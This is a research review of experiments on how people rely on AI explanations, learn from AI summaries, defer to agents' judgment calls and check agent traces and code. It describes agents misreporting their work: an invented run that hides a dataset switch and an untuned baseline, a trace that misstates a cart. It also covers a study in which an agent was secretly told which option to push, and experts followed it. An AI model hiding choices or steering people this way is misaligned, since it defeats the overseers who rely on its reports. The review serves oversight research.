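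The explanations did not significantly change how often people used the verdicts, whether these were right or wrong. But people who saw explanations read less of the evidence. About 56% opened every document, compared with 83% of those without explanations. Their decisions were not measurably worse, perhaps because the explanations quoted the documents and many people still checked at least one. Warren and colleagues warn that explanations could mislead people by quoting evidence selectively, especially when the documents are long.

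### Why the results differ

Mishra and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which AI advice improved people's performance, but explanations added nothing on average. The table shows how much the results vary around that average. The figures for Chen and colleagues combine their two groups and are derived from the accuracy and overreliance rates they report.

| Study and type of explanation | Correct advice followed, without → with explanation | Wrong advice rejected, without → with explanation |
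|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, reasons for the answer | 83.0% → 86.5% | 29.2% → 22.6% |
| Mishra and colleagues, reasons for the answer | 69.9% → 74.6% | 40.0% → 37.7% |
| Warren and colleagues, reasons for the verdict | 72.8% → 76.1% | 64.5% → 60.5% |
| Warren and colleagues, reasons for the level of certainty | 72.8% → 71.4% | 64.5% → 67.9% |
| *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, LSAT explanations | 62.5% → 89.2% | 27.5% → 47.5% |

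For the LSAT questions, the last column counts only people who rejected the wrong answer and found the right one. Only the LSAT explanations improved both rates. The differences in the two rows for Warren and colleagues could easily be due to chance.

One likely reason is the effort needed to check. The LSAT questions took little effort to check, and Warren and colleagues put their evidence one click away. But nothing on the screen could confirm whether a student with two absences had passed the course, and GPT-4o's explanation drew on the same table of facts that participants had already seen. Small obstacles also seem to matter. Warren and colleagues report that in earlier studies, only 10–28% of people followed links to outside sources, whereas 64% of their participants opened both documents for every claim.

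An explanation must also give readers some way to notice that the answer is wrong. In the LSAT experiment, the group that saw the expert-written explanations from Bansal and colleagues scored only 55.5%. One of Bansal's team had written a supporting argument for every wrong option, matching the tone and length of the arguments for the right ones. That would make the explanations convincing even when the answer was wrong, so readers could learn little from them. When the language model was wrong, its reasoning may have contained visible gaps. This is speculative, since the model's explanations may also have been clearer in general. If it is right, the benefit of the model's explanations could shrink as models get better at defending wrong answers.

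Explanations also seem less useful when people can't do the task themselves. In a follow-up to the visual puzzle experiment, people working alone solved 24.6% of the puzzles. Those who saw model-written explanations corrected 16.2% of the AI's mistakes, while those who saw the probability that the AI gave to each option corrected 37.5%. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The format may matter too, because readers had to connect a verbal explanation to a pattern of shapes, whereas an LSAT argument and its explanation are both text.

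The effect of expertise is less clear. The tutors in the study by Chen and colleagues followed less of the AI's wrong advice than the other participants did, but they also rejected more of its correct advice. Without AI help, they were right 69.6% of the time, compared with 71.4% for the other participants, so they may simply have been more willing to disagree with the AI. When they saw written reasons, their overreliance rose close to the other group's level. A researcher who knows a method well might respond differently, because she could immediately recognize an untuned baseline if the summary mentioned it.

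### Confidence changes less than reliance

The evidence that explanations raise people's confidence is surprisingly weak, although confidence should usually rise if explanations mainly reassured people. Warren and colleagues measured confidence on a scale from 1 to 7 and found averages of 5.70 with reasons for the verdict, 5.78 with reasons for the level of certainty, and 5.78 with neither. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), 48 people made parole decisions, and explanations about fairness did not significantly change their confidence or how often they agreed with the AI.

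Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found in their first experiment that people were more confident in the two-feature formula than in the eight-feature black box, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale. The difference was not significant when they repeated the experiment with lower prices.

People can rely more on an AI system without feeling more certain. For example, someone unsure about a car's price may accept the AI's opinion because it comes with reasons, and still feel unsure. A lab that checks for overreliance only by asking researchers how confident they feel could miss it.

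People can also be highly confident in their decisions whether the AI is right or wrong. Participants in the fact-checking study rated their confidence in their decisions at an average of about 5.8 when the AI was right and 5.7 when it was wrong. The difference was statistically significant, but far too small to help people decide which verdicts to check again.

### How research differs from these tasks

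Most participants in these experiments were students or people recruited online, and they made quick decisions. Those in the study by Bansal and colleagues took about 17 seconds per review and a minute per LSAT question. A researcher has more time and more at stake, and she can ask the agent questions or tell it to run another test. She may also have several long summaries to read, with no experimenter to make sure she reads them.

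A researcher also gets less feedback than the participants in these experiments. In both Bansal and colleagues' study and the study of persuasive explanations, participants learned after each decision whether they were right, so they had a chance to notice that convincing text sometimes accompanies wrong answers. A researcher may first learn that a comparison was bad when another group fails to reproduce it months later, and many results are never tested that way.

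The experimenters also set the AI's error rate, usually between 16% and 50%. People may check less when mistakes are rarer. Agreeing with the AI more often would then do less harm to their average accuracy, but the remaining mistakes could be serious, and the researcher doesn't know how common they are.

Many research choices have no single right answer, so it isn't always clear what appropriate reliance would mean. An experiment that scored the choice of product reviews as right or wrong would miss the unreported switch after a bad result, which was the real problem.

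The clue participants needed was also usually on the screen. The apartment listing showed three bathrooms, and the LSAT question included the statements that contradicted a bad argument. Participants still often missed the mistake. The researcher's page contained no such clue, so she would have had to suspect that something was missing and search the log for it.

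## Experiments on what people learn from AI explanations

In the experiments on reliance, participants could score well without learning anything. Someone who accepts a correct answer to an LSAT question gets the point whether or not she follows the argument. But a researcher has to use the information later, without help. A different set of experiments, on knowledge rather than reliance, bears on whether a summary prepares her to do that.

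### Ways of measuring knowledge

The simplest measure is a quiz that people take without the AI. If they also take it beforehand, experimenters can subtract what they already knew. Some then divide the improvement by the room there was for improvement, which gives the normalized gain

g = (after − before) / (1 − before),

where both scores are fractions of the maximum. A reader who goes from 40% to 85% has a gain of 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75, so she learned three quarters of what she didn't know.

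Other experimenters ask people to explain a topic in their own words, or to predict what a system will do with a new case. Many just ask people how well they understand. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people rated charts that explain AI systems, with and without an AI-written explanation beside them. The explanations raised people's ratings of their own understanding and trust. People may have learned more from the explanations, but these ratings can't confirm it.

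### Summaries of scientific work

People can learn a lot from an AI-written summary. In *KnowledgeGain* (Soós, Jiang and Wu, 2026), participants answered six questions about a scientific paper, read an AI-written news article about it, and answered the same questions again without looking back. Average scores rose from 41% to 86% with articles from one AI system and from 42% to 88% with articles from another. The second system had trained on articles chosen because simulated readers learned from them. Normalized gain was slightly higher with the second system (0.78 versus 0.72), but the raw improvement was almost the same.

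An earlier experiment in the same paper suggests roughly how short a summary can be. Thirty undergraduates in science and engineering read professional news articles, paper abstracts or promotional tweets about 30 topics. On average, they spent 168 seconds on a news article and scored 80%, 92 seconds on an abstract and scored 75%, and 36 seconds on the tweets and scored 49%. The tweets left out too much, but the extra time spent on news articles added little, since people did not learn significantly more from them than from abstracts.

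These quizzes covered facts that the source stated or implied, and the readers had already seen the questions, so they knew what to look for. The questions also came from the paper's abstract, which the AI-written articles were based on. A quiz built this way can't reveal anything missing from both the abstract and the articles. In the invented run, the researcher could answer all six questions written from the agent's page and still not know that the film reviews existed.

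Soós and colleagues also checked whether measures that don't require testing readers would predict learning. A language model's ratings of an article's accuracy, completeness, relevance and clarity were only weakly related to how much people learned from it, and so was the article's similarity to the abstract. A lab that asks one AI system to grade another's summaries for clarity would therefore find out little about what its researchers learn from them.

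In *ReLay*, Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) found that people scored higher on comprehension questions with tailored AI-written summaries than with expert-written ones. The 50 participants, who had no medical background, read three expert-written summaries of medical reviews. For three other reviews, they asked a chatbot at least three questions and then read an AI-written summary tailored to those questions. They averaged 9.83 out of 12 with the tailored summaries and 9.03 with the expert-written ones. Of the 50, 27 did better with the tailored summaries and 13 did worse.

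Tailoring may not explain the improvement. Everyone read the expert-written summaries first, and the two kinds differed in length and style. Participants had also already discussed the review with the chatbot, and thinking up three questions about a text is a good way to learn from it. In separate tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, adapting summaries to a reader's profile lowered the share of added explanations that the medical literature supported from 64% to 51%. Chan and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Guo and colleagues in which people understood human-written summaries better than AI-written ones, although they rated the two about equally.

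### Summaries compared with searching

Reading a summary spares people the work of finding and combining sources, and that work may be part of how they learn. Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun tested this idea in seven experiments with 10,462 participants, summarized in Digital Scholarship's *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025). Participants learned about a topic from either ChatGPT or Google, then wrote advice on it for a friend. According to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it’s shallow*, some of the experiments gave both groups identical facts, so any difference had to come from how people received them.

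People who had used ChatGPT reported shallower knowledge, even when its summaries came with web links. The advice they wrote was sparser and less original. Price (2025), in *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article*, reports that 1,501 evaluators who didn't know which tool the writers had used found the ChatGPT users' advice less helpful, informative and trustworthy. These ratings are useful evidence because they don't depend on the writers' opinions of their own learning.

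Some of the difference may come from motivation. PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* notes that the participants were paid volunteers with little stake in the topic or in the quality of their advice. Web search is also a better alternative than the one a researcher has, which is to read the agent's log. If she never gets round to reading the log, even a shallow understanding from the agent's page is an improvement.

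### Engineers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested how well people understood technical work they had done with an AI. They recruited 52 software engineers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, and gave them up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it. Half of the engineers, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI, which covered the ideas behind the library, reading code and finding bugs.

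The engineers with the AI assistant scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz than those without it. Anthropic, where both researchers did the work, gives the averages as 50% with AI and 67% without. The gap was largest on the debugging questions, which most resemble what a researcher does when looking for flaws in an agent's work. The engineers with AI did not finish significantly faster, although all of them completed both tasks and four of those without it did not.

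Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the engineers who had AI by how they used it.

| How the engineers used the assistant | Engineers | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
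| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The twelve engineers in the first three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as those without AI. The other twelve averaged about 33%. The engineers chose how to use the assistant, so this difference doesn't show that asking for explanations protects learning. Those who were more curious or more capable may have asked more questions, and would perhaps have done well anyway. The best score is also based on only two people.

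Getting an explanation was not enough to score well. Of the 25 engineers with AI whose recordings were available, 21 asked for at least one explanation, so at least eight of the twelve low scorers did. Spending more time wasn't enough either, since the slowest group scored worst, and engineers who retyped the assistant's code did no better than those who pasted it. The high scorers all used the answers to work something out. Shen and Tamkin suspect that errors helped in a similar way. The median engineer without AI ran into three errors and had to resolve them, compared with one for the median engineer with AI.

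### Does the reader's effort make the difference?

Other trials show a similar split between asking for understanding and asking for answers. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review, describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes in which access to an AI assistant raised people's scores on a later test without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among people who had used the assistant to explain concepts. Those who had used it to generate text lost their gains when they no longer had access to it. Here too, participants chose how to use the assistant.

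People who get answers from an AI assistant can do worse when they later work without it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) gave participants an assistant for a series of problems and then removed it. On math problems, they then did worse and gave up more readily than people who had never had the assistant. The review reports an average drop of about 0.42 standard deviations across 1,222 participants, concentrated among those who had asked for solutions rather than hints.

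A field experiment by Bastani and colleagues avoids some of the self-selection because the tools themselves differed. As Koch recounts, 994 students practiced math with one of two AI tutors or with neither. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better than the control group during practice but 17% worse on a later test without AI. The other tutor, which had safeguards intended to make students reason for themselves, raised practice scores by 127% and did much less harm to later test scores.

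So the effort itself probably helps people learn, rather than just being a sign of a good student. Reading seems to be enough to pick up stated facts, as in the experiments with science news. Learning to use those facts to debug something or solve a new problem appears to take some work by the reader, which a finished explanation makes easy to skip.

### Felt and tested understanding

The illusion of explanatory depth suggests that a reader who learned little from an explanation often won't notice until someone tests her. Chromik and colleagues (2021) looked for this illusion in people reading explanations of AI systems. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of such studies, reports that people's ratings of their own understanding consistently fell once they had to apply it. This suggests that a lab could easily check a researcher's understanding of a run by asking her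 to predict something about it from the summary before she approves it.

People can also find one kind of explanation easier to understand but learn more from another. In *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021), participants found an explanation of how the whole algorithm worked easier to understand than one that gave each factor's contribution to a single result, but they scored higher on the test of understanding with the latter. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), people understood the stated content of the types of explanation they found easiest well, but misjudged what those explanations left out. AI-written rationales and summaries could easily have the same effect on researchers.

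In the study by Chan and colleagues, participants' ratings of the summaries were almost unrelated to how well they understood them. But groups that learned less sometimes recognized it. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, engineers who worked without AI rated their own learning higher than those who used it, and some of the AI users wrote that they had been lazy or still had gaps in their understanding. Melumad and Yun's ChatGPT users also reported shallower knowledge, which was evident in the advice they gave. Surveys of a whole lab might therefore detect a real decline in understanding, but one researcher's feeling that she understands a project is weak evidence that she does.

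People also misjudge how well they do with an AI's help. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave 452 people 20 LSAT questions and offered them a bonus for accurately estimating their own scores. On average, those who used ChatGPT got 13.3 right and estimated 17.1, while those who worked alone got 9.7 right and estimated 13.6.

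Koch says this research shows a wider gap between performance and self-assessment with AI, but participants overestimated their scores by 3.8 questions with AI and 3.9 without. ChatGPT improved their scores but barely changed how much they overestimated them. In a first study of 246 people, all using ChatGPT, confidence averaged 82 out of 100 for correct answers and 77 for wrong ones. About 59% of them had mostly pasted in the questions and trusted the replies. People who knew more about the technology overestimated their scores slightly more, so familiarity with AI may not prevent this error in researchers who work with agents every day.

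Whether people overestimate or underestimate their own performance seems to depend on the task. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a six-question final test, and on average they guessed too low. Those who had worked without AI underestimated their scores by 0.9 questions and those with an ordinary assistant by 0.5, but the differences between conditions were not significant.

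A good result achieved with AI is a poor guide to what someone can do without it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people consistently did better on logic puzzles while using AI than they did afterwards on their own. A researcher whose agents produce sound papers could likewise overestimate her own grasp of the field.

### Researchers and their own projects

None of these experiments tested researchers on an agent's account of a project they had set up. These researchers might learn more than the participants did, because they know the field and care about the result. They might also read less carefully, because they already know the question and expect to understand the answer. Shen and Tamkin think agents would harm learning more than their chat assistant did, because agents require even less participation from the user, but they did not test this.

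The experiments also don't isolate the effect of a rationale, because the readers of science news learned about findings and the engineers could ask for anything they liked. To do so, an experimenter could randomly assign researchers to see an agent's results alone, see them with its reasons, or guess each choice before seeing the reasons. A week later, all three groups would answer from memory which datasets the agent had tried, how it had tuned each classifier and what it would probably do next. The experimenter would mark their answers against the agent's log rather than the page they read.

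## Experiments on people who supervise agents

When an AI system answers an LSAT question, the person only has to decide whether to accept the answer. An agent that carries out an analysis makes many choices along the way, and the person learns about most of them, if at all, from what the agent writes. Several recent experiments put people in this position. The one that most resembled research measured how often experts simply adopted the agent's judgment calls.

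### A coin flip behind each judgment call

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) notes that people usually assume experts who hand work to an agent still make the important decisions. To test this, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 practitioners of causal inference (the branch of statistics that estimates what an intervention changes) to analyze a dataset with Claude Code and recommend a policy (*Who's Aligned to Whom?*).

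A fictional farming cooperative offered its members an advice service, and about 40% of them had signed up. The board wanted to know whether to roll the service out to everyone or end it. The service had to raise productivity by about 3–4% to be worth keeping, but *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (新智元, 2026) points out that the board never said how to measure it. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) describes the five decisions that participants faced, each with two defensible options.

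| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| Method of comparison | Compare how much enrolled and other farms changed over time | Compare the two groups directly and adjust for their differences |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms only | The full membership |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Farms that produce more count for more |
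| Recommendation | Roll out | Discontinue |

Each of the first four choices could move the estimated gain by several percentage points, so together they could easily put it above or below the board's threshold.

For every participant and every decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favor. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, never to falsify data, and to change its mind if the data clearly contradicted it. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), no participant suspected that someone had assigned the agent's views.

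The coin flip solves a problem that affects most research on overreliance. When both options are defensible, nobody can count how often people accept a wrong answer. But experimenters can still measure how much the agent's lean matters. Let *a* be the share of people who choose yield per hectare when the agent favors it, and *b* the share who choose it when the agent favors the alternative. With a fair coin, the share of choices that match the agent's lean is

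1/2 + (*a* − *b*)/2.

If the agent has no influence, *a* equals *b* and people's choices match its lean half the time, even if most people prefer yield per hectare. Across the four analytical decisions, *a* exceeded *b* by 72 percentage points, so people's choices matched the agent's lean 86% of the time.

These participants had passed a test on causal inference, and 90% rated themselves proficient or expert, 新智元 reports. Neither experience, education, self-rated expertise nor trust in AI reliably reduced the agent's influence, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026). However, the participants were new to farming, and KIberblick notes that nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. With only 50 people, the trial could also have missed a moderate benefit of experience.

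### Persuasion or convenience

In 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its preference before the participant took a position. In 39%, the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option. KIberblick compares this to anchoring, in which the first number or proposal shapes the discussion that follows.

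Following the agent was not necessarily a mistake. An analyst who thinks two options are equally good can reasonably use the agent's preference to break the tie and save time for harder questions. But some participants started with a preference of their own. When the agent disagreed, they switched 60% of the time, about 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed. These figures probably rest on a small share of the 200 decisions, because the agent usually gave its preference first.

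The trial can't show how much of this influence came from the agent's arguments, because the researchers randomized only which side the agent took, and every participant's agent argued for its side. An analyst might have chosen yield per hectare because the argument convinced her, because the agent mentioned that option first, or because the agent was about to write the code for it and objecting would have taken effort. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants "were persuaded or went along".

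To separate these explanations, a trial could give one group only the agent's choice and another group the same choice with its reasons. In earlier experiments that made this comparison on simpler tasks, adding reasons usually raised agreement by only a few percentage points. If the same holds here, people would have followed the agent on most of these decisions without any rationale. It may not, because a half-built analysis is harder to reject than a bare answer to a question like "is this car overpriced?"

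The 86% should also be treated with caution because the agent was instructed to take a side. An ordinary agent might describe both options more often or express a weaker preference. Ordinary agents do seem to have preferences, though. KIberblick reports that an agent without assigned leans picked the same five options in 91% of runs. If many analysts use that agent and usually follow it, they will tend to reach the same conclusion for the same reasons. IT之家 reports that the researchers worry about this "false consensus", including in AI safety research. A lab that asks two people to repeat an analysis independently learns less from their agreement if both used the same model.

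### Whose reasons the analysts gave

When the 50 participants explained their choices after the task, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Participants remembered most of their decisions correctly, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Those who had followed the agent on every decision were as confident in their recommendations as everyone else.

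The low rate of mentions has an innocent explanation. Someone asked why she measured yield per hectare will naturally give the merits of that measure without mentioning the agent, just as she would not usually name a textbook where she had learned them. Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI only partly reveals its influence. The omission matters most to whoever reads the report next, such as a board member, who sees an expert's reasons for each choice and cannot tell that an agent supplied them.

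The agent's rationales were plausible and contained honest arguments, but they were unfaithful because a hidden instruction had determined which option the agent favored. Fifty people trained in finding causes spent about an hour with such rationales, and none guessed the cause. The sentence about clean labels in the invented run is unfaithful in the same way.

They would have found it hard to do so from the text, since the agent could make a good case for either option. An analyst who asked for the opposing case could at least have compared the two. But most of these participants could have explained their choices fluently to a colleague without making that comparison, so testing whether people can explain the work would not have revealed the problem.

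新智元 quotes Alex Imas of Google DeepMind, who described the results as a classic case of subliminal manipulation. That seems too strong, because the agent stated its views openly and the participants remembered what they had chosen. However, they could not see that the agent would have argued just as readily for the opposite.

### From the choices to the recommendation

The agent had much less direct influence on the final recommendation. When it favored rolling the service out rather than discontinuing it, the effect on participants' recommendations was 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). Herdağdelen and colleagues also found no firm evidence that the agent could get people to recommend a policy that contradicted their own estimate. That effect was 23 points and also not significant (p = 0.110). Both estimates are less precise than the 72-point effect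 because each person made only one recommendation but four analytical decisions.

The analysts seem to have been more independent at the end, but by then the earlier choices had largely determined their recommendations. An analyst who has estimated a 6% gain has a good reason to recommend rolling the service out, whatever the agent now argues. In an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance, the four coin flips alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time.

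This finding is the trial's strongest reason to care about small methodological choices. A supervisor who examines only the conclusion may think carefully about it and still reach the answer that the agent's earlier preferences led to. The 82% figure needs replicating, though, because it comes from one task that the researchers built around choices with large effects. The same deference would do little harm on a dataset where all the reasonable methods gave similar answers.

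KIberblick notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had begun. The delay weakens the protection that registration offers, but an effect of 72 points is unlikely to depend on the choice of statistical test. A more serious limit is that the study used a single task with synthetic data, so nobody knows how much deference would vary with the subject or the stakes for the analyst.

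### Fewer serious flaws, and more delegation

The agent also seems to have reduced serious flaws in the analyses. Of the 61 analysts recruited, 11 chose to work without AI. IT之家 reports that 55% of the analyses done without the agent had serious methodological or coding flaws, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 minutes with it.

These figures correspond to about six flawed analyses out of 11 and three out of 50. The gap is too large to attribute to chance, but the researchers did not assign people to the two groups. Analysts who turn down an AI agent may differ in skill, coding speed or how they work, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement the agent caused. Some improvement is plausible, because current agents write reliable code.

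If so, checking for errors would make the analyst's contribution look larger than it was. A reviewer would find fewer bugs and see an expert's name on the report. She would also find no fault with the choice of yield per hectare, which is a sound choice, but she wouldn't learn that the analyst had barely considered the alternative.

Delegating more can also lead to errors. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma et al., 2026), 20 professionals thought aloud while using the same agent on a data-science assessment that a major US company uses in hiring. Those who delegated more completed more of the assessment but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, so they finished less.

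This is consistent with the lower rate of flaws in the Anthropic trial, because everyone in the hiring study used an agent and they differed in how they used it. An agent could improve most people's work even if the people who delegate the most produce the least reliable work. However, the hiring study had 20 participants, who chose how much to delegate, so it can't separate the effect of delegating from the effect of knowing less to begin with.

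### Looking for errors in a trace

A supervisor could inspect the agent's trace instead of relying on a summary. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well this works, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, in which an agent carries out tasks in a web browser. Its trace shows the plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

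In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once with the existing trace. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes rather than daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at this task ended with a wrong answer. Five of ten attempts to collect a set of recipes also failed, but only one of nine attempts to order a pizza did.

The aquarium errors resemble those in the invented research run. For six participants, the agent could not find the youth price, so it estimated one. Only three of them noticed, and none of those three then found the correct answer. The agent also assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, whose residents pay a different price, and only two participants noticed that. The trace was detailed enough to show these choices, but participants found it long and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final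 result.

Sometimes the trace itself was wrong. According to the trace of the failed pizza order, the agent had put three items in the cart, but the cart contained two. The participant believed the trace, although they could have checked the browser.

### How a reasonable process became a reason to accept

The second study compared three shorter displays. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A "citation" display gave a written justification with links to screenshots. A "specification" display listed what a correct answer had to satisfy and the assumptions the agent had made. The researchers wrote all three by hand, and participants could still open the full trace. Participants then judged whether finished answers were correct, and two out of three answers were incorrect.

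People correctly judged 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the citations and 65% with the specification. They judged the right answers more accurately, at 92%, 83% and 100%. Each task took almost nine minutes with the specification and six and a half with either of the others. These differences are only suggestive because each display had its own set of tasks, and the specification's may have been easier.

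When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often defended it in their comments by pointing to the agent's process. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". Another thought the process looked reasonable and similar to what they would have done.

Comparing an agent's steps with what one would do oneself is a sensible check of the plan, but it doesn't test whether the agent carried the plan out correctly. Suppose an agent has to find the cheapest train on a Friday. It opens the railway's website, searches the route and sorts by price, but forgets to set the date. The answer is wrong, but a flowchart of those steps looks the same as if the date had been set. A reader who finds that the steps match what she would do takes this as evidence that the answer is right. A better plan reassures her more, even though the error was in carrying it out.

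The same check did catch errors when the plan itself was at fault. One participant noticed from the sequence of steps that the agent had never applied one of the criteria for choosing a hike. Participants also struggled when a display showed too little of the process, and they opened the full trace most often when using the specification. So removing the process from a summary would not solve the problem.

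A researcher would also have immediately approved the agent's plan in the invented run. The plan did not mention that only one of the two classifiers would get twelve attempts at finding good settings.

Involving people earlier, when the agent is planning, may not help. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite a 2025 study by He and colleagues, which found that involving users in planning does not support appropriate trust. Participants in the first study could review and edit Magentic-UI's plan before the agent started, but many of the agent's assumptions arose later, at points that nobody could have predicted from the plan. For example, the need to estimate a youth price arose only when the agent failed to find one. Someone who has approved a plan could even be slower to question the result, though these studies did not test that.

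### Faster checking and misplaced confidence

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the most promising features in one display. It listed each requirement with a green check, a yellow question mark or a red cross, then the agent's assumptions, and linked every item to the relevant part of the trace. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with the original trace. Half of the answers were wrong.

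The researchers report the differences as Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the measurements, with a slight correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. People who correctly found an error did so faster with the new display (*g* = −0.65). Across all tasks, the time saved was smaller (*g* = −0.29), and accuracy barely changed (*g* = 0.18). People who missed an error were much more confident with the new display (*g* = 0.85).

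The published averages also make it possible to work out how many answers fell into each group.

| | Original trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that people caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers that people accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after catching an error (1–7) | 3.54 | 4.23 |
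| Confidence after missing an error (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

People caught as many errors as before, so the small gain in accuracy came entirely from accepting two more right answers. With the new display, they were also slightly more confident after missing an error than after catching one or accepting a right answer (average 4.71).

The green checks may be partly responsible. The researchers wrote the list from the agent's own trace, so if the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the display showed a green check. One participant accepted a result because the planning steps, requirements and assumptions all made sense. Others verified the arithmetic or compared a screenshot with the text, and missed an error elsewhere. A list gives people more items to confirm, and confirming several of them feels like having checked the answer.

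These estimates are all imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the faster detection of errors runs from −1.54 to 0.12, which includes zero, and the interval for the rise in confidence only just excludes zero (0.01 to 1.88). Participants could also use a browser without restriction, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden differences between the displays. A researcher can't redo three days of an agent's experiments in five minutes, so she would depend on the display more than the participants did.

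### Defects that passed the checks

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, planted errors in a coding agent's work to see when people would find them. Each of the 36 participants used the agent for six short Python tasks. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another two, it had a visible defect that made the automatic checks fail. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, which broke a less obvious requirement but passed every check. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

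Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had usable results. The rate ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest. It also rose with Python skill, from 17% for beginners to 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced ones. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

Few participants simply accepted the code. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did more than run the required checks, such as trying an example or asking the agent to review its work, but these extra steps were often the wrong ones. In 23 cases, they made only generic checks, like rerunning the example they already had. In 40, they tested a risk specific to the task, and 35 of those tests produced evidence that could have exposed the defect. Participants recognized the defect in 30 cases and fixed it in 26. In the remaining two of the 65 cases, they fixed the defect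 by other routes.

In one task, the code had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Neither the supplied example nor a sensible test of cancelled charges would reveal this. Entering a charge and an equal refund exposes the defect, because the total should be zero. To find it, a participant had to think that refunds might be handled wrongly, try one, and understand the result.

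Participants who asked the agent to check its own code often skipped the first of these steps. Some copied the instructions back to the agent and asked it to handle unusual cases, or ran tests it had written. This can work if the person understands what the tests cover. Otherwise, as Dissanayake and colleagues point out, it looks like verification but adds no independent judgment about where the code might fail.

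### Why thoroughness was a better signal than confidence

After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the code met every requirement. Of the 43 ratings that followed a missed silent defect, 34 were a 4 or a 5. In the first round of three tasks, confidence averaged 4.30 when people had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they had missed it. They then saw how their solutions had performed. In the second round, they fixed 51% of the silent defects, up from 28%, but average confidence was still only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect (4.22) than when they had missed it (3.94).

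Participants were confident when they saw no problems, so a silent defect did not lower their confidence. Someone who never tried a refund saw working code and passed checks, just as someone with correct code did. One participant said of the checks and test cases, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct."

Participants also rated how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work, and this rating was more useful. People have some idea of how much they checked, even when they don't know what they missed. The rating averaged 4.14 when participants fixed a silent defect and 3.49 when they missed it. The sixteen people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves an average of 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed.

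Part of this difference could arise because participants gave the rating at the end, when having found a defect may have made them feel that they were thorough. But across all the tasks, including those with no defect, people also rated themselves more thorough when they had spent longer and run the code more often than they usually did. This suggests that the ratings partly reflect behavior.

A person's ratings indicated how much she checked only when compared with her own other ratings. People who generally rated themselves highly did not check more than people who gave themselves low ratings. A lab could therefore ask a researcher whether she examined this run more or less closely than her last few, and look again at any she examined less closely. If the lab started to reward high ratings, they would probably stop being informative.

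People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on silent defects that they fixed and 5.8 minutes on those they missed, though some of the extra time may have gone into the fix itself. When they succeeded, they also spent a smaller share of the time typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Software that counts clicks and messages to check whether someone is supervising an agent could easily misclassify careful reading as inattention.

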